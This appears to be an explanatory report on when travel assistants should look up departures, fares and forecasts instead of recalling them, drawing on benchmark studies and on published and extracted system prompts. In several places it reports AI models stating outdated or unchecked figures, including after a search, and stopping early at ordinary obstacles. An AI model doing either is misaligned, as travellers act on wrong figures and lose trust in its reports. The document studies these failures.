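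| Weather | Forecasts within hours; seasonal averages over decades | A forecast needs current measurements and a weather model | A seasonal average presented as a forecast |
| Station names | Rarely | No | The wrong one of two similar stations, an old name or an invented one |

The speeds are approximate, and a figure can be urgent even if it doesn't change every second. For example, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* puts forecasts and reservations in a middle group, below stock prices and live monitoring.

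A recalled distance can mislead a traveller even though towns don't move, because "how far is it?" can refer to at least three quantities: the straight-line distance, the walking distance and the driving distance. Say a restaurant and a station are 0.9 kilometres apart in a straight line, with a river between them, and the route over the nearest bridge is 2.6 kilometres long. At 5 kilometres an hour, the straight-line distance suggests a walk of 11 minutes, but the real walk takes 31. If the last train leaves in 15 minutes, a traveller who relies on the straight-line distance will miss it. The drive could be longer still if the bridge is only for pedestrians. Walking time also depends on hills, stairs and luggage, which distance doesn't measure.

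Calculating the distance still requires accurate coordinates. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 kilometres, so coordinates rounded to two decimal places can put a station more than 500 metres too far north or south. That error is negligible when measuring between two cities, but it can be larger than the entire distance between a restaurant and a nearby station.

Station names cause trouble in a different way because, unlike a time or price, a name can't be slightly wrong. Germany has a Frankfurt on the Main and another on the Oder, hundreds of kilometres apart. If a railway renames Brackenford Town as Brackenford Central, older web pages will keep the old name and the model may continue to use it. The model may also produce a nonexistent "Brackenford Parkway", because many British towns have a station called Parkway. If the assistant then uses a wrong name in a lookup, the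 timetable service may return correct times for the wrong station.

### Figures that memory handles well

A rail distance between two large cities is usually safe to recall. It rarely changes, many sources repeat it, and a traveller who wants a rough idea of the journey won't mind an error of a few kilometres. If the distance has a 1 percent chance of changing each year and the model had a 98 percent chance of learning it correctly, the recalled figure has about a 97 percent chance of still being right after 18 months, compared with 42 percent for the departure in the same calculation.

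A model can recall the usual July temperature in a well-known city fairly reliably. The figure is an average over many years, so one more summer barely changes it, and travel guides and climate tables repeat it often. The approximate length of a common flight and the name of a capital's main station are similarly reliable. All of these would be less reliable for a small town, even if they changed just as slowly there, because the model would have seen them less often.

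A remembered figure can be safe for one question and unsafe for another. An average of 25°C can answer "How warm is it in July?" but not "How warm will it be on Saturday?", which needs a forecast, even though 25°C would look plausible there too. Likewise, a rail distance from memory is fine for comparing two routes, but not for working out a fare that the railway charges by the kilometre.

### How current models do without search

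Researchers have long sorted questions by how fast their answers change. FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues published in 2024, has 600 hand-written questions, including ones whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast. Newer studies reuse parts of it to test current models.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took 49 of its fast-changing questions, all of which require combining several facts. They tested models with and without web search. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models reasoned at length:

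| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 57 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 49 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 43 | 80 |

From memory, these models got between three and six out of ten questions wrong. A later training cutoff did not guarantee a better result. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the oldest training data but still beat both Claude models, though it led Sonnet by only four questions. Reasoning made a large difference. Without search or lengthy reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered only 45 percent correctly, which fits what Calderon and colleagues found, that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

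The questions were easier than a traveller's in two ways. Each prompt stated the year that the answer should refer to, and because that year was 2025 for 33 of the questions and earlier for the rest, the models could have learned many of the answers in training. Someone who asks about tonight's train in December 2026 has neither advantage. However, the questions needed several steps of reasoning, which "When is the last train?" does not, and none of them was specifically about travel.

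Hu and colleagues also used 64 questions from SealQA, a set that experts had refined until leading models consistently failed on it. About a third of the questions referred to 2026, after the cutoff of all four models. GPT-5.4 answered 30 percent correctly without search and 55 percent with it, so search did not prevent all errors. The low score without search is partly due to how the experts selected the questions.

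Tests of this kind also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compares the answer keys of older tests with current facts from the web, because a fixed key can mark an up-to-date model wrong. About three quarters of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found had once been correct but were now out of date.

FreshQA's division into slow and fast is also too coarse for travel, where a timetable may last for months and a fare for an hour. Piryani and colleagues built a successor, RecencyQA, with 4,031 questions in twelve classes that range from "within an hour" to "never". They tested how well six open models could predict how soon each answer would change. Without examples, the models chose the exact class for 29 to 40 percent of the questions and came within one class for 60 to 76 percent. The labels are imperfect, since another language model produced them and human judges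 agreed with only 76 percent of a sample. The six models were also weaker than the best commercial ones. Still, a model that often misjudges how long an answer stays valid can't reliably identify which of its own figures are out of date.

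## Deciding whether to look a figure up

An assistant asked when the last ropeway down a mountain leaves can look the time up, state it from memory or decline to give one. A lookup takes a few seconds and may also involve a small fee. A time stated from memory may be wrong, which could leave the traveller on the mountain overnight. If the assistant declines, the traveller has to find the time elsewhere.

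### The expected cost of each choice

Let e_m be the chance that a figure from memory is wrong, and e_t the chance that a figure obtained with a tool is wrong. L is the loss from acting on a wrong figure, c is the cost of a lookup, including the wait, and D is the cost of getting no figure at all. The average cost of each choice is then:

- stating from memory: e_m × L
- looking up: e_t × L + c
- declining: D

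Looking up beats memory when (e_m − e_t) × L > c, and memory beats declining when e_m × L < D.

In an invented example, a model's memory of a ropeway's closing time has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the operator's timetable service has a 3 percent chance. Missing the last descent costs €200, and a lookup costs 5 cents. Answering from memory then costs the traveller €60 on average, and looking the time up costs €6.05. The lookup is worthwhile whenever L, the cost of a wrong answer, is above about 19 cents (0.05 ÷ 0.27). Almost any wrong closing time costs more than that, so the assistant doesn't need a good estimate of L to decide.

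The assistant does need an estimate of e_m, its error rate from memory, to decide whether to decline. If the traveller can walk to the ropeway station and read the notice there, getting no answer might cost €10. Answering from memory is then better than declining only if e_m is below 5 percent. At 30 percent, the traveller is €50 better off with no answer than with a guess. Looking the figure up is also better than declining, but only slightly. If the tool's error rate rose from 3 to 5 percent, the expected cost of a lookup would be €10.05, and declining would be slightly better.

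An assistant can also look the time up first and decline only if the search fails. Suppose the search visibly fails one time in ten and otherwise has the same 3 percent error rate. Declining after a failed search gives an average cost of €6.45. Answering from memory in those cases raises the average to €11.45, almost twice as much.

L is the average cost of a wrong answer. If half the wrong times are too early and cost €10 in waiting, and half are too late and cost €200, L is €105. Answering from memory then costs €31.50 and the lookup costs €3.20, so looking the time up is still the better choice.

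### When memory wins

Memory is the better choice for a rail distance between two large cities if the traveller only wants to compare two routes. Say the recalled distance has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and an error would cost the traveller 50 cents. Even a tool that never made a mistake would save only 1.5 cents on average, less than the 5 cents a lookup costs. A lookup with that tool would be worthwhile if an error cost the traveller more than €1.67, which is possible if the traveller is using the distance to work out a fare.

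A tool can also be less accurate than memory. If a map service confuses two towns with the same name, e_t may be larger than e_m, and a lookup then makes the answer worse even if it is free.

### How well models choose

Nobody tells the assistant e_m and e_t when a question arrives. In most products the model itself decides whether to search, without calculating anything. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how good these decisions are. They divided the problem into three parts:

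- *Need* is whether the model's answer without the tool falls below an acceptable standard.
- *Utility* is the score with the tool minus the score without it, which can be negative.
- *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the cost, or, if only a limited number of calls is allowed, whether the model spends them where they help most.

Utility depends on need, because a tool can't improve an answer that is already perfect. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on the tool, since a search may return useless pages or the model may misread good ones.

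The researchers tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Three tasks used web search: describing 500 entities mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, answering 500 questions from real users, and answering 314 short factual questions. The other three used a calculator. Each model did each task under three conditions: without the tool, required to use it, and free to choose whether to use it. The researchers then calculated the best possible score by taking the better of the answers with and without the tool for each question.

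These are the web search results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the open models. A score of 1 is perfect, and the percentages show how often each model searched.

| Model and task | Never searched | Always searched | Own choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-5.5, users' questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
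| GPT-5.5, short questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, users' questions | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, short questions | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have on the entities, but often for the wrong ones. It scored 0.85, the same as without any searches, although 0.94 was possible.

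No real assistant could reach the best possible score of 0.94, because that requires knowing both answers in advance. The score also includes some luck, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, and picking the better of two attempts would raise the score even if searching made no difference. The true gap between the model's choices and good choices is therefore probably smaller than 0.09.

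### Searches that made good answers worse

GPT-5.5 did worse on the short questions when it had to search, scoring 0.57 instead of 0.65. Searching changed about 11 percent of the answers from wrong to right and about 19 percent from right to wrong.

GPT-OSS-120B's results on the 500 entities suggest that whether searching helps depends on how good the model's answer from memory already is. Searching improved 44 percent of the 350 answers that were poor or middling, and made 32 percent of the 150 good answers worse.

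One of the entities the model wrote about was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and all its claims were correct. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It then wrote about the two clubs, and only 58 percent of its claims were correct. A traveller could have the same problem if a station shares its name with a hotel or shopping centre.

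The scores have some weaknesses. For the entities and the users' questions, another language model extracted the claims and checked them on the web, and people reviewed only 100 of the responses. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have made search look less useful than it is.

### Spending a limited number of lookups

GPT-5.5's roughly 160 searches for the entities in this study cost $0.94, or about 0.6 cents each. Most of the 5 cents in the ropeway example would be the traveller's time, since a ten-second wait at €15 an hour costs about 4 cents.

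A company may still limit the number of lookups. Suppose an assistant planning a day trip may make only one. With the error rates from the ropeway example, looking up the last descent saves €54 on average before costs. Looking up a museum fee that might be wrong by €4 saves €1.08, and looking up the rail distance saves at most 1.5 cents. The assistant should therefore look up the last descent.

Models are bad at this kind of ranking. Wu and colleagues told the open models what each call cost and how many calls they had left. Most made fewer calls as the price rose, but they regularly went over budget and often used calls on questions where searching helped little. When the prompt gave the price and the total budget but not the number of calls left, none of these models controlled its spending. A company with a fixed budget should therefore have ordinary software count the calls and decide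 which figures to look up first.

### From stable facts to fares and forecasts

Most of the questions in the study had stable answers. The short ones included "What is the birthplace of Usher?" and "Which country produces DaHong Pao?" (a Chinese tea). GPT-5.5 already answers many of these correctly from memory, so searching can correct few answers and could introduce errors into many.

Friday's fare is different because the model has no correct memory of it that a search could replace with a wrong answer. In the terms used by Wu and colleagues, the need for a search is as high as it can be, and its utility depends entirely on the tool. Their finding that many searches are useless or harmful therefore doesn't carry over to fares and forecasts, but their finding that models misjudge their own need probably does, and the mistake does more harm there.

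Whether the tool finds the right answer is a separate problem. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, compared questions about fixed facts with questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models could make up to two searches per question, in tests that Kale ran in August 2026:

| Model | Fixed facts, from memory | Fixed facts, with search | Changed facts, with search |
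|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% |

Search raised accuracy on the fixed facts for all four models, unlike in some tests by Wu and colleagues. The changed facts were harder, even though Kale chose ones that a few targeted searches should find. Most errors came from badly worded queries and poor choices of source. A separate system built on Google Search got 91 percent of the changed facts right with GPT-5, so the search tool, rather than the questions, caused much of the problem.

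Facts that change within a day may be harder still. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models on current information over six days in January 2026, and the best two averaged 46 percent. They often relied on short excerpts in search results instead of opening an authoritative page.

When error rates are this high, looking up a figure and simply repeating it can be worse than declining to answer. GPT-5 got about 29 percent of the changed facts wrong. At that rate, a lookup for the last ropeway would cost €57 on average, compared with €10 for declining. At the Google system's 9 percent error rate, a lookup would still cost about €18. Answering from memory would cost €200, because an answer that predates the change is certain to be wrong.

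These percentages don't apply directly to travel, because none of the questions was specifically about a ropeway or a fare. A request to the operator's timetable service should also be much more reliable than an open web search. Judging by the percentages, though, a travel assistant probably needs such a service for high-stakes figures and should decline to answer if all it has is an unconvincing search result.

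### A signal inside the model

Models may contain better information about whether they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. To test this, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built When2Tool, described in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. It has 18 kinds of task in three groups: calculations, factual questions and procedures with many steps, such as finding a free slot among 15 meetings. Each kind has three levels of difficulty. For example, an easy factual question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented place that the model can learn about only from the tool.

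By default, the six open models in the test used tools too much. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed anything. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced use by about half a call per task, but accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on average and by 11 on the hard tasks, where the models most needed the tools.

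Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't solve the problem either. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83 to 48 percent because it described tool calls without making them.

The researchers then looked at each model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while reading a question, before it writes anything. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on 900 tasks to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

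They also used the classifier to steer the models. If it predicted a tool was necessary, their software started the model's reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." Otherwise, the reply began with a sentence saying the model could solve the task directly. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

The signal seems to be weaker for more realistic questions. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers on their entities, and these scored between 55 and 80 percent on the same measure for the six open models. Classifiers that predicted whether a search would help were less reliable, as expected, because the model's hidden state can't contain what the search will return.

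Outdated figures are probably the hardest case. A model may have an internal signal that something is missing when it is asked about an invented town, but if it learned the old 22:47 departure, its hidden state may look the same as for a train that still runs. The model may also be wrong about how much time has passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that models place the present within a year of the end of their post-training data, so a model in its second year of use could treat last year's timetable as current. When2Tool has no timetables, fares or forecasts, so it would be useful to test a classifier on departures that changed after training.

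Most travel companies couldn't use this method with a commercial model, because they send text to the developer's service and get text back, without access to the model's hidden state. But the developer could build such a classifier into the product.

### When to look a figure up again

A looked-up figure can also go out of date. If a traveller asks about a hotel rate at noon and returns to the conversation at six, the assistant has to decide whether to reuse the earlier result or fetch a new one.

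The same kind of calculation shows when to look a figure up again. If a figure changes at an average rate λ, the chance that it has changed after a short time t is about λt, so the expected loss from reusing it is about λtL, where L is the loss if it is wrong. If a new lookup costs c and is as reliable as the first, it is worthwhile once t exceeds c/(λL). With c at €0.05, a hotel rate that changes twice a day, with a loss of €10 if it is wrong, is worth checking again after less than four minutes. Baggage rules that change every two years, with a loss of €40, are worth checking again after about 22 hours.

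*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested whether models take elapsed time into account. The researchers created 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, including train delays, flight bookings, hotel rates, tide heights, trail conditions and baggage rules. In each conversation, the assistant had already used a tool, and the user then asked a question that the earlier result might answer. Every conversation had three versions, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours for a train delay, and three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules.

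For each version, at least five people judged whether the assistant should call the tool again. The researchers dropped the versions on which the judges were unsure, which left 3,016 of 5,592. They scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often the model called the tool when the judges wanted a call, and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always called the tool, or never did, would score 50 percent.

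The best model scored just over 55 percent without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65 percent with them. This is a poor result, especially as the researchers had already removed the unclear cases. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most a few points.

The models seemed to judge how old a figure was partly by the length of the conversation. They made more calls after many messages, even when about the same amount of time had passed. The reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before answering contained a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini noticeably but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. It greatly improved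 how five small open models handled scenarios that weren't in their training data.

Many of the 18 models were small, and o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, so newer assistants may do better. The scores also measure agreement with people's preferences, and people may underestimate how quickly a fare changes. Still, a company can avoid the problem by attaching an expiry time to every tool result and having its software repeat the lookup once that time passes.

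However, fetching a page again doesn't guarantee a current answer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports tests in which a web page changed between two questions. OpenAI's service fetched the new version but answered about 60 percent of the follow-up questions from the old one, while Anthropic's service never did this.

### A flat rule or case-by-case judgement

A flat rule requires a lookup for every figure of a certain kind, however confident the model is. The alternative is to let the model decide for each question. The studies above give a good reason to use a flat rule, since models often search when they don't need to and fail to search when they should. For instance, Mistral Small skipped the search on most of the news questions that Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave it.

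The two mistakes also have very different costs. In the ropeway example, a needless lookup wastes 5 cents, while skipping a necessary one costs €53.95 on average, more than a thousand times as much. A method that avoids 38 percent of lookups, as the classifier in When2Tool did, would save 1.9 cents per question. It would lose money if it skipped a necessary lookup more than once in about 2,800 questions. The 1.7-point loss of accuracy in When2Tool is about one question in 59, though on different tasks. No method described here comes close to the reliability that the ropeway would require.

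Training a model to make better decisions could eventually solve this, but it can also make the model's confidence less informative. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a small model for correct decisions about tools. Its decisions improved overall, but the share of cases they class as wrong decisions with low uncertainty rose from 34.5 to 70.2 percent, so a rule such as "search if unsure" would have missed more of the mistakes. Their own method, which also rewards the model for being less certain when it is wrong, raised accuracy further, from 72 to 81 percent.

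The main argument for letting assistants judge when to search is that needless searches cause delays and can make answers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search on 825 prompts, and Amani and colleagues had it answer them again with search turned off. The answers with search were more complete but slightly less accurate, scoring 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy compared with 3.41 without it. The other three models they tested became more accurate with search. All four scored higher on the prompts where they had chosen not to search, which suggests that they can recognise some questions they don't need to look up, although those prompts may have been easier.

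Delay can also matter more to some travellers than it does on average. A traveller running for a train that leaves in two minutes may have time for the assistant to send one request to a timetable service, but not for it to read ten web pages.

Another objection is that searching can make a model less willing to decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models less likely to decline those that don't. The effect is worse when the search results are irrelevant, and it builds up over a long conversation. Models declined more often when the results included evidence against the question's premise. A traveller asking for the date of the 2026 festival in Jurilovca would risk being given a false one, because there was no date to find. A flat rule should therefore require the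 assistant to search but never require it to give a figure afterwards.

It should also allow for asking the traveller a question. Zhou and colleagues list four possible acts, the three above and a request for missing information. If a traveller asks for the fare to Frankfurt, the best first step may be to ask which Frankfurt they mean.

Most of these objections concern stable facts, unanswerable questions or poor search tools. They are weak objections to a rule that the assistant must always look up departures, closing times, fares and forecasts, provided that it has a reliable service for them and may decline to answer when that service fails. Memory is often wrong about these figures, errors can be expensive, and a lookup costs a few cents. The assistant can use its own judgement about whether to look up the distance between two cities or the usual weather in July, because a compulsory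 search would mostly add delay.

Dividing figures by kind still leaves some hard cases. When a traveller asks "How far is the station?", for example, it is often unclear how much an error would matter. A map request takes little time, so the assistant should make one whenever the traveller might be about to set off.

A flat rule must also be enforced outside the model's instructions to remove the choice completely. Amani and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-chat the search instructions of o4-mini, a model that searched on 634 of their 1,000 prompts, but GPT-5.3-chat's searches rose only from 140 to 169. Wu and colleagues used software to force the tool call in their compulsory condition. A travel company can do the same by running the timetable search before the model starts its answer.

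## How the rule is written into assistants' instructions

When a company writes a rule requiring its assistant to look up every departure time, small differences in wording change what the assistant may do. An instruction to search for the last train, for example, does not forbid the assistant from answering "22:47" from memory after the search.

### A strict rule for an airline's agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The airline has 300 flights between 20 US cities, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the database. The agent's system prompt is a policy document that gives the current time and the rules on baggage, changes and cancellations. The researchers wrote this policy as a simplified version of real-world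 policies.

Under the policy, the agent may use only information that the user or the tools supply. This is the strict form of the lookup rule and covers every kind of figure. The agent may not quote a typical fare between two cities from memory, even as an estimate.

The wording still has gaps. If a customer writes, "A second bag is $30, isn't it?", the agent could confirm the price without checking, because the customer supplied it. Read literally, the rule also excludes the policy document as a source, although the agent has to apply the baggage allowances in it.

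Calculated figures are another unclear case. In one example from τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The customer booked at 18:00 on May 14, and the current time is 15:00 on May 15, so the agent correctly offers to cancel. The booking's age, 21 hours, does not appear in any tool result, so a rule that allowed only figures copied from a source would forbid the agent from stating it.

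τ-bench provides little evidence on whether agents obey this part of the policy. An agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state and its replies contain the required information. It could add an invented lounge fee and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a successful score doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy, since it might, for instance, process a return without the customer's confirmation.

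In these tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 35 percent of the airline tasks and 61 percent of the shop tasks. When each shop task was repeated eight times, it succeeded every time on about 25 percent of them. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, that figure would be about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and often failed at others. A company testing its own lookup rule should repeat each question many times, because an average can hide a few questions that the assistant nearly always answers from memory.

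### From offering a search to searching first

General-purpose assistants have looser rules. In early 2025, the instructions for Claude 3.7 had the model offer to search when its knowledge might be out of date. A traveller could therefore get an outdated time and overlook the offer to check it. The instructions for Claude 4, released that spring, had the model search immediately on topics that change quickly.

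*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), a text extracted from the product, goes further by requiring the model to search before "EVERY factual question about the present-day world", however confident it is. The text lists facts that "cannot come from training data", including what something costs and whether a law still applies. It also explicitly rejects the older practice of answering from memory and offering to check.

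This instruction is close to the conditional form of the lookup rule, with a very broad condition. It clearly covers fares, and tonight's last train counts as a fact about the present-day world. Tomorrow's weather is not literally a present-day fact, but a model is unlikely to read the instruction that narrowly. The text also has the model use the actual current year in its queries to avoid a common mistake, since searching for "latest iPhone 2025" in 2026 would return old results. A search for a winter timetable can fail in the same way if it includes the wrong year.

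The instruction requires a search but doesn't require the answer to come from the results. A model could search, find nothing useful, give a time from memory and still comply. This may be one reason why Amani and colleagues found claims in replies written after a search that matched none of the pages returned.

Extracted texts need some caution because a model asked for its instructions may omit or invent parts. This one is labelled as leaked on April 22, 2026, but it gives the current date as May 4, so either the label is wrong or somebody replaced the text later. But long passages match the prompt that Anthropic published for the same model almost word for word, so the text is unlikely to be entirely invented.

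*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares extracted prompts for two later models. The Claude Fable 5 prompt suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt replaced these numbers with "as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more".

The change could help or harm travellers. The older wording discouraged a second search for a single fact such as the last departure, even though the first might return the weekday timetable on a Saturday. Breunig thinks that the older instruction may have led Claude to follow the suggested numbers too literally. The newer wording permits a second search, but it leaves the model to decide how many calls are "needed", and the studies of search decisions described above suggest that models often misjudge this.

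### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its consumer apps, but these don't contain the instruction to search first. The April 16 entry for Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) tells the model to give its most recent information on current events, say that it may be outdated and direct the person to web search. This passage applies mainly when search is switched off. In the extracted text's version, the model searches without asking permission.

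The two versions probably belong to different settings of the same product. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction that he couldn't find in its published prompt. The model replied that the core prompt is followed by blocks for whichever features are switched on, including web search and citations, and that Anthropic doesn't publish these blocks. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the extracted text. Anyone who reads only the published prompt will therefore probably miss the product's strongest lookup rule.

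The published prompt for Opus 4.7 contains a related requirement. The model may say that it has no access to something, such as the person's location or any external data, only after it has searched for a suitable tool and found none. It must also search again if the first results were off target, and use a tool before asking the person for missing information. The Sonnet 4.6 prompt, published two months earlier, has none of these requirements.

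Such a duty matters for travel because, according to the extracted text, many tools, including ones for the user's location and real-time data, don't appear in the model's list until it searches for them. A model with no timetable tool in its list might tell a traveller that it can't look up trains, and a model without the traveller's location can't say how far away the station is. The prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June 2026 no longer contains the duty, though it may have moved to one of the unpublished blocks.

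In September 2026 Anthropic added a passage about figures. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) requires the model to say when it cannot verify a "specific figure", name or fact that it states. If the model has no real basis for the figure, it must say that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

This wording improves on the June version, which told the model to say so if it was "not certain" that what it recalled was true. A model that learned an old timetable well may be highly confident in 22:47 even if that time has since changed. It is easier to determine whether the model has checked the time, because a lookup leaves a tool result in the context.

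The new passage still lets the assistant give the traveller the exact time of 22:47, as long as it adds that it couldn't verify it. Under the same prompt, caveats should be brief, so the warning may be only a few words long. The model must also decide whether it has a "real basis" for a figure, which requires distinguishing an old memory from an invention, and models are unreliable at this.

### OpenAI and Google

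OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats the problem as one of uncertainty and has no special rule for prices or timetables. The first edition, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 editions say that a model that is unsure should express its uncertainty and, where appropriate, gather more information or check its answer with its tools.

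In the ranking, a wrong answer stated without hedging, such as "22:47", comes last. The ranking doesn't determine whether the assistant should give a hedged guess or no answer, because a hedged guess ranks above no answer if it is right and below it if it is wrong. The advice to use tools has the same weakness as Anthropic's June wording, since it applies only when the model is unsure.

According to Google's 2025 documentation, developers can give a Gemini model access to Google Search, and the model then determines whether a search would improve its answer. If it searches, the reply includes data linking passages to web pages. A similar feature uses information about places from Google Maps, and Google requires apps to display the Maps sources. Switching on these features doesn't require the model to look anything up, so a travel company that wants a search for every closing time has to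 add that rule itself.

The table applies four of these wordings to the question about the last train from Brackenford.

| Wording | Must the assistant look it up? | May it give 22:47 from memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline policy, Yao and colleagues | Only if it wants to give a time | No |
| Extracted prompt, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* | Yes | Not before searching; unclear afterwards |
| Published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic | No, it recommends web search to the user | Yes, if it says that it couldn't verify the time |
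| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | If it is unsure | Yes, if it is confident or expresses its uncertainty |

None of the four both requires a lookup and clearly forbids a remembered time afterwards. The airline policy comes closest, but an agent could obey it by declining to answer without ever using its tools. A railway could combine the two requirements in a few sentences:

*Before you give a departure time, fare or station name, call the timetable tool. State the figure only if it is in a tool result or in these instructions, or if you can calculate it from figures that are. If the user suggests a figure, check it before you confirm it. If the tool returns nothing, do not use a figure from memory.*

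This wording would need testing like any other, but it closes the gaps described above.

### The system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest place to put the rule, because a travel company can change it within minutes without the model developer's help. A company may wrongly assume that the developer has already put the rule there. Anthropic states that the system prompts for its apps do not apply to its API, the service through which other companies send text to Claude. Willison confirmed the difference in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, and he got a much less specific answer than the app's instructions would have allowed. A travel company that builds on the API therefore does not get any lookup rule from the app's prompt.

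A company can weaken its own rule by lowering the model's "effort" setting, which makes Claude search less often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists the default as high, but low effort is cheaper and faster, which makes it tempting for a company running a busy travel chat.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends low effort for quick exchanges and large volumes of requests, which suits questions about train times. It also warns that on long tasks at low and medium effort, the model is more likely to stop early, sometimes at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. If the timetable service is slow, the assistant might give up when a second request would have succeeded. A company can limit costs by using low effort for most of the conversation and raising it for individual messages, such as a question about a last departure.

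A rule that works on one model may not work on its successor. The guide for Fable 5.2 tells developers to review instructions written for earlier models and to repeat their tests of the effort setting. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* points to separate advice for each model, including advice on search for Claude Haiku 5.5 and on what triggers tool use in Claude Opus 4.8. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test its lookup rule again, even if the rule's wording is the same.

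On Fable 5.2, resuming a conversation with a changed system prompt can cause an error, so Anthropic tells developers to use new system prompts only in new conversations. If a traveller began planning a trip in October and the railway added its lookup rule in November, the assistant may still be working from the October instructions when the traveller returns in December. The railway would have to add the rule to the newest message instead of the system prompt.

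Adding the rule near the latest question may also help in new conversations. *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the Italian version of Anthropic's guide, describes a system message that applies to a single turn and that the developer resends each turn. The guide uses this message to encourage the model to make several tool calls at once, but it could also contain a one-line rule about looking up train times.

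Rare lapses add up over a trip. If lapses are independent, an assistant that follows the rule for 98 percent of figures has about a 67 percent chance of following it for every figure in a set of 20.

### The tool's description

Each tool has a short description of what it does and when the model should use it. A railway could write in the description of its timetable search, "Use this for every question about departures, including ones you think you can answer." Because the rule is part of the tool's description, a hotel that borrows the search for its own assistant doesn't have to write the rule again.

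An instruction in a tool's description works only if the description is in the model's context. In a product that hides most tools until the model searches for them, the model presumably reads a timetable tool's description only after searching for such a tool. An instruction there never to answer from memory would then come too late for questions the model answers without searching. The system prompt therefore has to contain at least a line telling the model to search for a tool.

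A tool's description is also a poor place for a rule about all figures. The timetable tool's description can include instructions on when to look up trains, but instructions about museum fees don't belong there, and no description covers figures that the company has no tool to look up.

### Training

A developer can also train a model to look things up without being instructed to. This training affects every product built on the model, including those of companies that never thought about the problem. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, training did far more than reminders to help small models decide when to repeat a lookup.

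A travel company usually can't train a commercial model itself on when to look things up, and it can't read what the developer trained. The developer must also choose one habit for very different uses, such as a traveller asking about a ropeway, who wants a web search, and a programmer asking how to sort a list, who doesn't. The habit can change from one version to the next, and a company may notice only when its assistant starts giving times it hasn't checked.

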